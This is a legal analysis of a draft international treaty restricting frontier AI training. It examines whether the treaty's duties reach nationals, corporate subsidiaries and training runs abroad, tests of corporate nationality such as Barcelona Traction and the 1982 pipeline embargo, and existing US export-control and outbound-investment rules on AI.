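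The agreement's text gives more support to reading "jurisdiction" as territory than to reading it as including nationals abroad. Its purpose favors the broader reading, since according to the drafters' note on Article I, a breakout by anyone, anywhere, must not happen even once. Article I also uses "jurisdictions" alongside "borders", so the word ought to add something. But the next sentence of that article mentions "non-Party states and jurisdictions", where the word plainly means places. Article V also suggests territory, because it requires large chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

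Article IV(1) avoids much of this difficulty because the phrase there describes the entity rather than the training run. The company that rents chips abroad has its registered office and engineers at home. It is therefore within the home state's jurisdiction even if "jurisdiction" means only territory, and the home state must not permit it to conduct the run, wherever the chips are. Opening a foreign branch would not let the company avoid this prohibition, since a branch is legally part of the company.

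A foreign subsidiary might help a company avoid its home state's rules, because it is a separate legal person. If the company sets up a subsidiary in a non-party state and the subsidiary trains the model with local staff, the entity conducting the training run is outside the home state's territory. The home state would then have to argue for the wide reading of "jurisdiction", or show that the parent company was itself conducting the run.

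The draft is less clear about individuals because it does not define "entity", which more naturally describes an organisation. An engineer working in the home state is at least on its territory, but a citizen who has emigrated and trains models for a foreign developer is not, and may not be an "entity" either. Article IV therefore probably places no duty on the home state in that case.

Article IV restricts permitted training runs abroad, perhaps more than its drafters intended. American and Chinese inspectors must approve each permitted run above 10^22 FLOP in writing while at the training facility. A company based in a party could therefore not train above that threshold in a non-party state unless the host let the inspectors in. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule against making the most dangerous chemicals outside the parties' territories.

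Article IV obliges parties to ban training runs but has no clause on punishment. The draft's only express duty to enact penalties, in Article IX(1)(b), covers "domestic" people and organisations that do restricted research. "Domestic" most naturally means based in the country. On that reading, the United States would have to enact penalties for a Canadian doing restricted research in Seattle, but not for an American doing it in a non-party state.

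### Whether the duties "travel with people"

The draft restricts research as well as training because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22. A researcher who takes a new method abroad may therefore weaken the chip limits more than a company that rents a few chips there. There are also fairly few such researchers. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds.

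Article VIII(4) comes closest to covering nationals abroad. It forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, and its examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The drafters explain in their note that they listed so many activities to deal with research split between countries, such as when a company in one country hires an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. Each state is supposed to be responsible for its own part.

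Territorial duties work well if the chips, the company and the employee are all in countries that are parties. If only the chips are outside those countries, parties can still act against the company and the employee. If only the employee is outside, parties can still regulate the company and the chips. But if all three are outside, no party has a territorial duty concerning any of them, even if the employee is an American citizen and the company is a subsidiary of an American firm. Only a rule based on nationality or ownership would cover that case.

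Paragraph 4 addresses only states, which also leaves a gap inside the parties' own territory. Under the general law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct is not normally an act of the state. Suppose a private foundation in a party pays for banned research in a non-party state. The government has funded nothing, so it has not broken paragraph 4. Article VIII(3)(b) obliges it to stop entities from doing banned research, but a foundation that only provides money is arguably not doing research. The note assumes that each state must prohibit and prevent these activities, but the paragraph itself would need to impose that duty.

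In a later post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI makes a stronger claim. It says the duties not to assist "travel with people and organizations", and it cites paragraph 4 as making it unlawful for "Parties and their persons" to enable banned research anywhere. It adds that researchers need to know they risk arrest even if they move to a non-party state. Neither "their persons" nor "anywhere" appears in paragraph 4. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI stays closer to the text, saying that signatories may not assist banned research or permit it within their jurisdiction.

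The draft does not itself create the risk of arrest. A state can arrest a returning researcher only if its law made the conduct abroad an offence. Some parties would probably enact such an offence, but no article obliges them to. A statute that copied the phrase "domestic researchers" would be unlikely to cover an emigrant, and in the United States the presumption against extraterritoriality would make prosecution even harder. The draft also has no extradition clause, so if a researcher wanted in one party changed planes in another, the agreement would not require the second state to arrest them. Parties could adopt the policy the post describes, but the treaty would need an express clause to require it.

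Some milder measures in the draft could still apply to researchers who move abroad. Article IX suggests interviewing people who used to work on restricted topics and monitoring their employment. It also lets a researcher's "home state" oversee the interview, but doesn't specify whether that means the state of citizenship or of residence. The post also suggests funding jobs in safer research, which would make former AI developers more expensive for other states to hire. These measures could reveal that someone had left, or persuade them to stay, but they would not make restricted work abroad illegal.

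Scher and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that parties might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Nationality would still limit prosecutions. The International Criminal Court can try only crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's national, unless the UN Security Council refers the case or a non-member accepts the court's jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China is a member.

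### Chips, import bans and force

The MIRI design relies more on controlling chips than on controlling people. Article VI sets a presumption against selling or transferring AI chips to non-party states or to entities outside a party. This applies regardless of the buyer's nationality, so a company from a party would have trouble equipping a data centre in a non-party state. Foreign customers could still rent chips inside party states, under monitoring, though the drafters mention banning such rentals as a possible further step.

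MIRI expects the chips already in non-party states to wear out or become obsolete, so chip controls would make a nationality clause less necessary over time. The clause would matter most at the beginning, when chip controls would help least. With only two founding parties, many chips and much of the chipmaking equipment would be in countries that had not yet joined, and a company could rent what was already there.

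MIRI's post also proposes banning imports of AI services developed in non-party countries. The concern is that firms there could skip safety and monitoring costs and undercut competitors in party countries, giving those competitors a reason to lobby against the agreement. The draft agreement's fifteen articles contain no such general ban. Article XII mentions trade restrictions only as a response to credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence.

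An import ban would depend on where a developer built the service, so it would treat a local firm and an American company's offshore subsidiary alike. That would remove much of the profit from training a model offshore and selling it back home. It would have little effect on a developer who kept the model for internal use, sold it only in other non-party states or released it for anyone to download. It would also penalise careful developers in non-party states along with reckless ones. MIRI accepts this because it wants staying outside the agreement to be expensive.

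As a last resort, Article XII of the draft allows parties to sabotage, seize or destroy hardware, even in a non-party state, where there is credible evidence that it is being used to pursue superintelligence. Parties would normally try sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans first. Article II presumes that unauthorised development in breach of the training limits has this aim. A non-party would not have agreed to any of this, and a treaty between other states cannot take away its rights under the UN Charter. This is a strong practical argument for a nationality clause, which would let the home state act first, for example by fining its own company or prosecuting the directors, long before anyone considered attacking a foreign data centre.

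### Other treaty designs

A shorter draft treaty from 2023 would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulated those above 10^21. Its main clause obliges each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of the banned systems. The clause doesn't mention territory, jurisdiction or nationality, so read literally, the duty has no geographical limit. But a government that wanted to do little could cite a later article, in which each party accepts responsibility for regulating developers who act "under said State Party's jurisdiction". The draft would take effect after two ratifications, so it too could start with almost every country outside the treaty.

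The draft treaty's ban on possession and use partly makes up for its vagueness about conduct abroad. If a company trained a banned model in a non-party state, it could not lawfully bring the model home or run it there, whether or not the training was lawful. This rule is easy to defend because it is territorial. But it applies only after the model exists, which is too late if the danger is the training itself or the theft of the finished model abroad.

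The first phase of *A Narrow Path* consists of national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, and the second adds international institutions to guard against rogue development by states and private actors. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critical review of the plan, treats it as a treaty proposal and describes the first phase as a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Because national law comes first, each state would have to decide for itself whether to cover its companies abroad. If the first states to legislate covered only conduct on their own territory, the international institutions would later have to persuade them to change statutes that companies had already planned around.

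Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts from national regimes, but links companies to a state more clearly. Belfield asks how a government can make safe the systems trained in its territory "or by companies headquartered in its territory". A company headquartered in the state would therefore be covered even when it trained on chips abroad. However, the quoted phrase is the main support for extending the regime to training abroad. Elsewhere Belfield describes the goal as assurance about training runs inside the state's territory, and the proposal has no rule for individual citizens.

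In Belfield's design, an international agency would harmonise the national regimes and monitor firms and data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. A separate agreement would withhold large quantities of the most advanced chips from states without a certified regime. Belfield expects exporters to refuse to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by not regulating them. Governments could also make a company's access to chips depend on its compliance. A company that trained in a haven might then lose its supply at home, and its home state could impose this penalty without sending anyone abroad.

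Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a system that covers only civilian AI and leaves the regulation of firms entirely to domestic authorities. An international body would certify whole jurisdictions against minimum standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could restrict chip exports to those jurisdictions. States might have to adopt these trade rules to be certified themselves. If so, a state that did not adopt them would lose its market access, and enforcement would no longer depend on each government's willingness to act alone.

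Certification makes the developer's nationality largely irrelevant. An American company that trained a model in an uncertified country would face the same import ban as a local competitor. The difficult case is again a company whose engineers work in a certified state but rent chips in an uncertified one. The proposal's outline does not define when AI is "from" a country, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover that company's model. Customs officers would also struggle to discover that a manufacturer had used a particular model to help design a car part. The certifying body could close much of the gap by certifying only states that regulate their own companies' training abroad, but the trade sanctions would then support a nationality rule instead of replacing one.

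### Three specimen clauses

The three illustrative clauses below do not come from any of the drafts. "Covered activity" means a training run or research that the treaty bans or requires approval for. Each clause assumes an exception for activity that another party has lawfully approved on its own territory, so that nobody needs two licences for one run.

> **Illustration 1 (individuals only).** Each Party shall prohibit its nationals who are natural persons from carrying out, directing or knowingly assisting a covered activity anywhere, and shall make violations punishable under its law.

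This clause would create the risk of arrest that the MIRI post describes, at least for citizens, but it does not cover their employers. The home state could prosecute an executive who directed a banned run abroad, but the treaty would not require it to fine the company or withdraw its licence. The company could also give the work to foreign staff. Foreign researchers who moved away after years in the home state's laboratories would be free to use what they had learned there.

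> **Illustration 2: individuals and incorporated firms.** Each Party shall prohibit its nationals, and all legal persons incorporated under its law, from carrying out, directing, financing or knowingly assisting a covered activity anywhere. It shall provide effective criminal or civil penalties for violations.

Drafters need at least this clause if they want duties to follow both people and organisations. The word "financing" covers the private foundation, and also a parent company that pays for a subsidiary's banned run. The clause does not cover the foreign subsidiary itself. If the subsidiary raised its own money and bought its own computing time, the home state would have to prove that the parent had directed or knowingly assisted the run, and most of the evidence would be in another country. A company headquartered in the home state but incorporated elsewhere would also fall outside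 the clause, although territorial law would still apply to whatever it did in the home state.

> **Illustration 3: individuals, firms and controlled subsidiaries.** In addition to the duties in Illustration 2, each Party shall require its nationals and the legal persons incorporated under its law to ensure that no legal person they control, wherever incorporated, carries out a covered activity. A person controls a legal person if they hold more than half of its voting rights or can appoint a majority of its board.

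The third clause places the duty on the parent rather than the subsidiary because foreign governments have objected more strongly when a state treated subsidiaries on their soil as its own nationals. The home state would need to prove only that the parent had control and failed to prevent the run, and no longer that the parent took part in it. A host government might still object that the parent was imposing another country's law on a local company.

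A joint venture with two equal owners, or a firm that depended on a minority investor for its chips, could fall outside the definition of control. A corporate group could also move its top company to a non-party state. The original company would then be a subsidiary, and the clause would no longer cover sister companies that the original company did not control. None of the three clauses would apply to a developer founded, owned and staffed in a non-party state. The parties could influence such a developer only by other means, such as controlling its access to chips or to their markets.

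## Which companies count as a state's own

The second and third specimen clauses link a company to a state by incorporation, the legal act that creates the company. Other tests of corporate nationality are based on where the company has its head office, or on who owns or controls it. Some large AI developers have different nationalities under different tests. Tencent's listed parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its managers run it from Shenzhen, and its largest shareholder is Dutch.

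### What each test catches

Almost every company has a single state of incorporation, which it can change only through a formal legal step. But a test based on incorporation does not depend on where the company does its work. Under this test, a company that exists in a state only on paper counts as that state's own, while one that has a thousand engineers there but is registered elsewhere does not.

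A company's registered office is its official address for legal papers. It seldom adds anything to a test based on place of incorporation, because places such as Delaware and the Cayman Islands require their companies to keep a registered office locally, and an agent can supply one for a fee. A headquarters test depends on where senior managers run the business. It covers the firm with a thousand engineers if its managers work in the same state, but it requires evidence of where they work. If the chief executive lives in London, the head of research is in Paris and the board meets by video, both the United Kingdom and France have a plausible claim.

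Tests of ownership or control give a company the nationality of whoever holds its shares or votes or appoints its board. They let a state claim a foreign subsidiary that the other tests would usually assign to the host state. They don't produce a clear result for a company with thousands of small shareholders, and the result can change whenever someone sells a block of shares. A low threshold, such as a quarter of the votes, could give one company several home states at once.

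### Barcelona Traction

The leading authority is Barcelona Traction (International Court of Justice, 1970), a case Belgium brought against Spain. The company was Canadian, and its subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its shareholders lost the business. Belgium sought compensation for Belgian shareholders who, it said, owned 88% of the company.

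The court held that Belgium could not bring the claim. The traditional rule gives the right to protect a company to the state under whose law it was incorporated and where it has its registered office, in this case Canada. The judges noted that some states protect a company only if its management or most of its owners are also theirs. But they found that no absolute test of "genuine connection" had won general acceptance.

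The case concerned diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up a claim against another state over harm to one of its nationals. It did not concern a state's power to regulate. A single claimant makes sense in diplomatic protection, since Spain should not have to answer two governments for the same loss, whereas several states routinely regulate the same company. So the judgment is good evidence of what "national" normally means for a company, but weaker evidence that a state may never use another link when it legislates.

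The facts were also unusually favourable to the traditional rule. Barcelona Traction had been Canadian for more than fifty years, kept its accounts and share registers there, and had held board meetings there for many years, so the court did not have to decide how to treat an empty shell. The court also accepted that the law sometimes disregards a company's separate legal identity ("lifting the corporate veil"), for instance to stop people from evading legal obligations. If a developer set up a shell company purely to dodge a ban on training runs, the developer's home state could cite that passage, but it could not use an exception for abuse to justify a general rule covering every foreign subsidiary.

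### Branches, subsidiaries and the Soviet pipeline

An American law on American companies also covers their foreign branches, which are legally part of them. If an American developer sets up a subsidiary in Singapore instead, the subsidiary has Singapore's nationality under the traditional rule, even if the American parent owns every share. Forming a subsidiary takes little more than a registration form and a fee, so a nationality rule that covered branches but not subsidiaries would be easy to avoid.

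In 1982 the United States tried to regulate the foreign subsidiaries of American companies directly. Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, traces the dispute to December 1981, when the Polish government declared martial law. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and stopped American firms from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European manufacturers already had some of the American rotors they needed for the pipeline's turbines, and could still deliver part of the order. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the embargo to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. The extended embargo applied even to contracts they had already signed. The US Commerce Department estimated that it affected about seven subsidiaries and thirteen licensees.

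The new regulation covered any organisation, "wherever organized or doing business", that was owned or controlled by American citizens, residents or companies, or by anyone physically in the United States. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) points out that a French company would have fallen under the embargo if its French owner had taken a holiday in America.

Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, had the earliest delivery date. The American government sent its instructions through the parent. The French government responded with a requisition order directing the subsidiary to finish and deliver its compressors, so the company could not lawfully obey both governments. On 26 August French police supervised the loading of the ship, and that afternoon the Commerce Department cut Dresser-France off from all American exports.

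The European Communities' legal protest, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982), accused the United States of trying to impose its nationality on companies incorporated and registered in Europe. It acknowledged that Barcelona Traction was about diplomatic protection but argued that the judgment reflected a general principle, which goes somewhat further than what the court decided. Its territorial argument was stronger, since the regulation required European companies, working in Europe with European technology, to ask Washington for permission to export. The Community accepted that nationality and territorial jurisdiction may sometimes overlap, but objected that these companies were not American.

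A Dutch court agreed in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to supply a French buyer with equipment destined for the Soviet Union, then refused to deliver because of the embargo. On 17 September 1982 the District Court in The Hague ordered it to perform the contract. The court considered the nationality principle, the protective principle and the effects doctrine, and found that none of them justified the American rule. It also cited a 1956 treaty between the two countries that links a company's nationality to the law under which it was formed. Voetelink (2022), in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*, describes Sensor as the only recorded court case on the application of the pipeline regulations. The ruling has modest legal weight because it was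 made at first instance in summary proceedings, but it was decisive for Sensor's managers because a court that could penalise them locally had ordered them to do what American law prohibited.

The US Supreme Court had used the same test three months earlier in Sumitomo v. Avagliano. It treated a Japanese group's wholly owned subsidiary as American because the subsidiary was incorporated in the United States. That case also involved a treaty, and both governments agreed that the treaty based a company's nationality on its place of incorporation. Courts on both sides seem willing to apply a test that states have fixed in advance.

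Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, before American courts could rule on their legality. According to Cogswell, a study for Congress concluded that the dispute had damaged relations with allies while the Soviet Union seemed little affected. The US government did not give up its legal claim. A senior State Department official argued that successive administrations had asserted jurisdiction over American subsidiaries abroad when substantial American interests were at stake. Voetelink thinks this control theory has no basis in the nationality principle, since a company's nationality is separate from that of its shareholders.

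An AI treaty would avoid this conflict between its parties, because the host state would have the same ban. The conflict would be just as serious if a subsidiary trained a model in a non-party state that wanted the data centre, much as France wanted the pipeline contracts.

### Making the parent answer

The current American rules on Iran still place the prohibition on the subsidiary itself. The *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), issued by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, implemented an act of Congress by extending the Iran embargo to American firms' foreign subsidiaries. The section *Prohibitions on foreign entities owned or controlled by* in the Code of Federal Regulations forbids any foreign entity "owned or controlled by a United States person" from knowingly doing business with Iran that would be illegal for an American. But Congress imposed the civil penalty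 on the American parent, so the United States can collect a fine at home without first bringing a foreign company before an American court.

This reach is unusual even in American law. Most US sanctions programmes apply to citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and people in the country. A commercial guide, *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, describes the Iran programme as the only one under the main modern sanctions statute that extends most of its prohibitions to American-owned foreign firms. The Cuba programme, which rests on an older statute, has a similar reach.

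European Union sanctions generally bind companies "incorporated or constituted under the law of a Member State", a phrase Voetelink quotes from a regulation on cyber-attacks. Since June 2024 the Russia sanctions have also required EU companies to make their best efforts to ensure that the foreign companies they own or control do not undermine the measures. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a court in Amsterdam has provisionally ruled that the Russia sanctions bind Boskalis LLC, a Russian company, as well as its Dutch parents, which goes further than the text. In 1982 a Dutch court refused to apply American law to a Dutch subsidiary. Courts may interpret their own side's sanctions more broadly than a foreign government's.

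Ordinary company law cannot replace an express duty on the parent. Owning a subsidiary's shares does not normally make a parent liable for what the subsidiary does, and a claimant has to show that the parent itself was at fault. In 2021 a Dutch appeal court held that Shell's parent company owed a duty of care to Nigerians harmed by a subsidiary's oil pipeline. But such cases take years and begin after the damage, so they would do little to prevent a training run. An implementing law could instead make it an offence for a parent to fail to prevent a banned run by a company it controls. British bribery law already has a similar offence, which a company commits if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

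A duty on the parent would not remove the conflict with the host state. Dresser-France received its American instructions through its parent, and the French government overrode them anyway. A host state could do the same by ordering a local subsidiary to complete a training run.

A draft of the third American Restatement, which Cogswell discusses, would have resolved that case in the host's favour. The draft let the United States regulate foreign subsidiaries that Americans substantially owned or controlled, but did not let it forbid what the host state required. In an AI treaty, that exception would let any non-party cancel the ban by ordering a subsidiary to do what the ban forbids. A better rule would excuse the parent only for what it could not stop, and still require it to withdraw its money, staff and technology and to report the run. A frontier run needs all three for weeks or months,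 so a parent that withdrew them might well end the run.

### The tests applied to AI developers

The table shows the position at the end of 2025. "Control" means holding more than half of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board, as in the third specimen clause.

| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States (Delaware) | United States | United States, through a trust that can elect most of the board |
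| OpenAI Group | United States (Delaware) | United States | United States, through a non-profit foundation that appoints the board |
| DeepMind's British company | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | United States, through Alphabet |
| DeepSeek | China | China | China, through its founder |
| Baidu's listed parent | Cayman Islands | China | China, through its founder's votes |
| Baidu's wholly owned Chinese subsidiary | China | China | Cayman Islands one or more steps up, China at the top |
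| Tencent's listed parent | Cayman Islands | China | Nobody; the largest shareholder is Dutch |

The American laboratories count as American under every test. Their companies are created by American states, not the federal government, so a federal statute should cover companies organised under the law of the United States "or of any state", as the 1982 regulation did. DeepMind's British company counts as American only under the control test. If Britain and the United States were both parties to the treaty, the British company would need a British licence to train in Britain, and its American parent would need to make sure it had one.

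Incorporation works badly as a test of nationality for the Chinese groups. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent each have a listed holding company in the Cayman Islands and most of their operations in China. The Cayman Islands are a British overseas territory, and Britain usually decides whether a treaty it joins will extend to them. A treaty that used only incorporation could therefore make Britain responsible for the foreign activities of Tencent's holding company, although Britain has no practical control over the people who run it. If Britain did not extend the treaty to the islands, no party would be responsible for those activities.

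China would still have full territorial power over laboratories in Beijing and Shenzhen, but its nationality rule could miss training done abroad. If a Cayman parent set up a company in Singapore, and that company used its own staff to train a model in a non-party state, the group's Chinese operating companies would be sister companies with no control over it. Even the third specimen clause would not require China to act against the group unless a Chinese citizen controlled it or a Chinese company took part in the run. Baidu would fall within the clause because of its founder, but Tencent has no such controller. An offshore holding company can thus put part of a group beyond a nationality rule even though nobody chose the structure for that purpose.

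Some of these groups also control companies without owning them. Chinese law restricts foreign investment in certain internet businesses, so Chinese individuals hold the shares in the licensed company, and contracts give the offshore group the profits and the power to direct the company, which lawyers call a variable interest entity. The contracts usually let the group direct the shareholders' votes, but it is arguable whether the group then "holds" those votes. That question need not be settled under the statute behind the American rule on Iran, which also counts anyone who otherwise controls an entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions. The third specimen clause should include similar words.

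### Choosing a test for the treaty

A company should count as a party's own if it is incorporated under that party's law or if its senior managers run it from that party's territory. This would bring the Cayman parents within China's duty. A headquarters test also has firmer legal support than a control test, because managers in Beijing who order a run abroad are acting on Chinese territory, so China could rely on both nationality and territory. American rules on exporting advanced chips already look at where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

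The treaty would need to define headquarters so that a company could not choose its location simply by listing an address. One usable definition is the place from which a company's senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. The US Supreme Court adopted this definition in Hertz v. Friend (2010) to decide which cases federal courts may hear. A treaty could presume that this place is the head office listed in the company's latest official filing, and let any party show otherwise.

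When a company controls a foreign subsidiary, the law should place a duty on the parent rather than treat the subsidiary as a national. The home state can then reach a British or Singaporean subsidiary through a company that is plainly its own. The duty could not depend on majority ownership alone, because Tencent could then avoid it by setting up a training venture in which it held 49% and supplied all the engineers. But with a broader definition of control, two parents from different states will more often both qualify. This overlap is acceptable for a ban, since each parent can refuse to take part, but for a licence the treaty would have to name one state to take the lead.

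Parties would have to apply the same minimum test. Suppose state A claims only companies incorporated there and state B claims only companies headquartered there. A company incorporated in B and headquartered in A could train in a non-party state without falling under either nationality rule, while a company incorporated in A and headquartered in B would fall under both. If every party had to claim companies that were either incorporated or headquartered there, the gap would close and only the double claims would remain.

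Double claims are the lesser problem. A second, identical ban adds almost no burden for a company that already obeys the first. A second licensing system adds more, and its conditions could conflict with those of the first for the same run. When the run takes place in a party's territory, the exception in the specimen clauses already removes most of this burden, because that party's approval is enough. For a run in a non-party state, the treaty could give the headquarters state the first right to license it and require other parties to accept the decision, including a refusal. The company's managers and usually its records are in that state, so it can check the application more easily than a state where the company is only incorporated.

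## Existing rules that follow nationals into foreign AI work

The United States already regulates what its citizens and companies do for AI projects in other countries. These rules are part of security law and do not implement any treaty. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports, and the Treasury restricts investment in rival countries' technology companies.

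The main rules apply to a "U.S. person". According to the law firm Robinson Cole, the investment rule defines this as citizens, permanent residents, American companies and people in the United States, the same group that most American sanctions bind. The export-control definition also includes "protected individuals", according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*. These are mainly refugees and people with asylum. An American company's foreign subsidiary is not a U.S. person under either definition.

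| Rule | Who must obey | What it restricts | What they must know | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for weapons and military intelligence (15 CFR 744.6) | U.S. persons anywhere | Unlicensed work, supply or finance for listed foreign programmes | That it may help such a programme | In force |
| BIS statement on AI training, May 2025 | U.S. persons and suppliers of advanced chips | Helping to train models for firms based in China and some other countries | That the model will serve weapons or military intelligence | Guidance, not a regulation |
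| Outbound investment (31 CFR Part 850) | U.S. persons, who must also restrain foreign firms they control | Investing in certain Chinese AI developers | What a diligent inquiry would have shown | In force; replacement proposed |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chip exporters and data-centre companies | Placing advanced computing power abroad | No special requirement | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| Deemed exports | Anyone holding controlled technology in the United States | Releasing it to a foreign national | No special requirement | In force |
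| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic | Access to two models by any foreign national | No special requirement | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |

A wilful breach of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. Violations of the investment rule carry much the same maximum penalties under an emergency-powers statute. The American chemical weapons statute, by contrast, caps the civil penalty at a flat $100,000.

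### Working for a foreign weapons or intelligence programme

Most export controls apply to an item, such as an American chip, wherever it goes, but a smaller set applies to people. *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* extends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to certain activities of U.S. persons "wherever located". Section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, sets out what they may not do without a licence.

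The prohibited act is "support", which includes shipping a foreign-made item from one foreign country to another, arranging such a shipment, and performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help a listed end use. The listed end uses are nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make chemical weapons precursors, and military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. No American product has to be involved, so an American who takes a job with a Chinese military intelligence agency needs a licence even if the agency uses only Chinese computers. BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

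BIS can also notify U.S. persons that a type of work carries enough risk to need a licence. It did this in October 2022 for work involving advanced chip factories in China. An American who services equipment at such a factory needs a licence if they know it makes advanced chips, even if they know of no link to weapons. For some equipment, they need one even if they don't know that the factory makes advanced chips. The restriction covers people who authorise deliveries, carry them out or service the equipment, but not clerical staff who only arrange the paperwork.

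The chip-factory restriction exempts individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country, unless a company based in China or another restricted country owns most of the employer. An American engineer can do work for a Dutch toolmaker that would need a licence if the toolmaker were Chinese, presumably because the Dutch government can be trusted to control what its own companies sell. A similar exemption would be useful in an AI treaty. An implementing law could exempt citizens who work for developers that another treaty party supervises, so that engineers wouldn't each need permission from their own government.

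### Helping to train a model

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied these restrictions to AI. BIS had determined that training AI models on advanced chips could enable weapons and military-intelligence uses in China, Macau and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. It warned suppliers against providing chips for such training and separately warned U.S. persons against any service or employment that may assist it.

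The test is where the customer has its headquarters, so the location of the training run does not matter. Suppose an American engineer in a Malaysian data centre helps train a model for a company based in Beijing. The engineer needs no licence if the model is for online shopping, but needs one if they know that a Chinese military intelligence agency will use it. The difficult case is a general-purpose model that the agency might adopt later. "Knowledge" in the export rules includes awareness of a high probability of such use, and a court can infer it from wilful blindness, but a general suspicion of Chinese companies would probably not be enough.

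BIS's statement on AI training is weaker than its chip-factory restriction. BIS put the factory notice in the regulation itself and removed the need to prove knowledge of a weapons link. It addressed AI training only in guidance, and the August 2026 text of section 744.6 still did not mention training. Even so, the guidance increases what the government expects companies to find out about their customers, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American exports, for training such models even if they had broken no rule.

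None of this would affect an American company that rented chips in Malaysia to train its own model. BIS restricts training based on whom it helps and sets no limit on the size of the run.

### Investing in a foreign developer

The outbound investment rule has been in force since 2 January 2025 and currently covers investments in companies linked to China, Hong Kong or Macau. According to Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a U.S. person may not invest in such a company if it develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. The ban also applies to companies developing systems meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

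Below those limits, the investor may go ahead but must notify the Treasury within 30 days if the system used more than 10^23 operations. The investor must also give notice for smaller systems if their developer intends them for certain uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots. The higher general threshold is 10^25 operations, which is also where the EU presumes systemic risk, but the Treasury uses it to identify militarily useful models, not unsafe ones.

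The rule covers buying shares, lending on terms that resemble ownership, building facilities in China, and forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner anywhere in the world. The joint venture provision is useful for treaty drafters because it applies to a company's decision to form a venture, even one the company would not control. An American company taking 49% of a Singaporean venture, for example, would still need to comply when forming it.

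The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) sets a broad knowledge standard, which covers what the investor knew, what it realised was highly probable, and what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. Officials look at the questions the investor asked, the contractual assurances it sought, and whether it ignored warning signs such as evasive answers. The Treasury can order an investor to sell a prohibited stake.

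The test for a Chinese company is broader than the test for an American one. A company counts as American if it is organised under American law or present in the United States. It counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in China, managed from there, or at least half owned by Chinese persons. Tencent's Cayman Islands parent therefore counts as Chinese, but a Cayman company managed from California would not clearly count as a U.S. person for what it did abroad. A government may reasonably define its rivals' companies more broadly than its own in a security rule, but not in a treaty that needs one common test.

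Foreign subsidiaries are not U.S. persons, so the rule places a duty on their American parents. Section 850.302, *Actions of a controlled foreign entity*, requires the parent to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a deal that would be illegal for an American. Control means more than half of the votes or the board's voting power, and general partners and fund advisers also count as parents. The Treasury considers factors such as the parent's agreements with the subsidiary when judging whether the parent did enough. Placing the duty on the parent avoids the direct claim of jurisdiction over foreign companies that caused the pipeline dispute of 1982. The duty is also milder than one to "ensure" that a subsidiary does not train a banned model, because a parent that made a serious effort and failed would have a defence.

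A related provision, *Knowingly directing an otherwise prohibited transaction*, deals with Americans in senior jobs at foreign firms. An American partner in a London fund may not approve an investment that would be illegal for an American fund. If the partner steps aside and lets colleagues decide, the London fund may invest. An AI law could impose a similar duty on citizens who direct foreign laboratories, but recusal would do little there, because the training run would go ahead without them and pose the same risk.

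### The 2025 statute and the proposed replacement

The outbound rule began as an executive order. On 18 December 2025 Congress gave it a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which also extends it to countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that the existing rule stays in force until the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027. The Treasury proposed them on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December.

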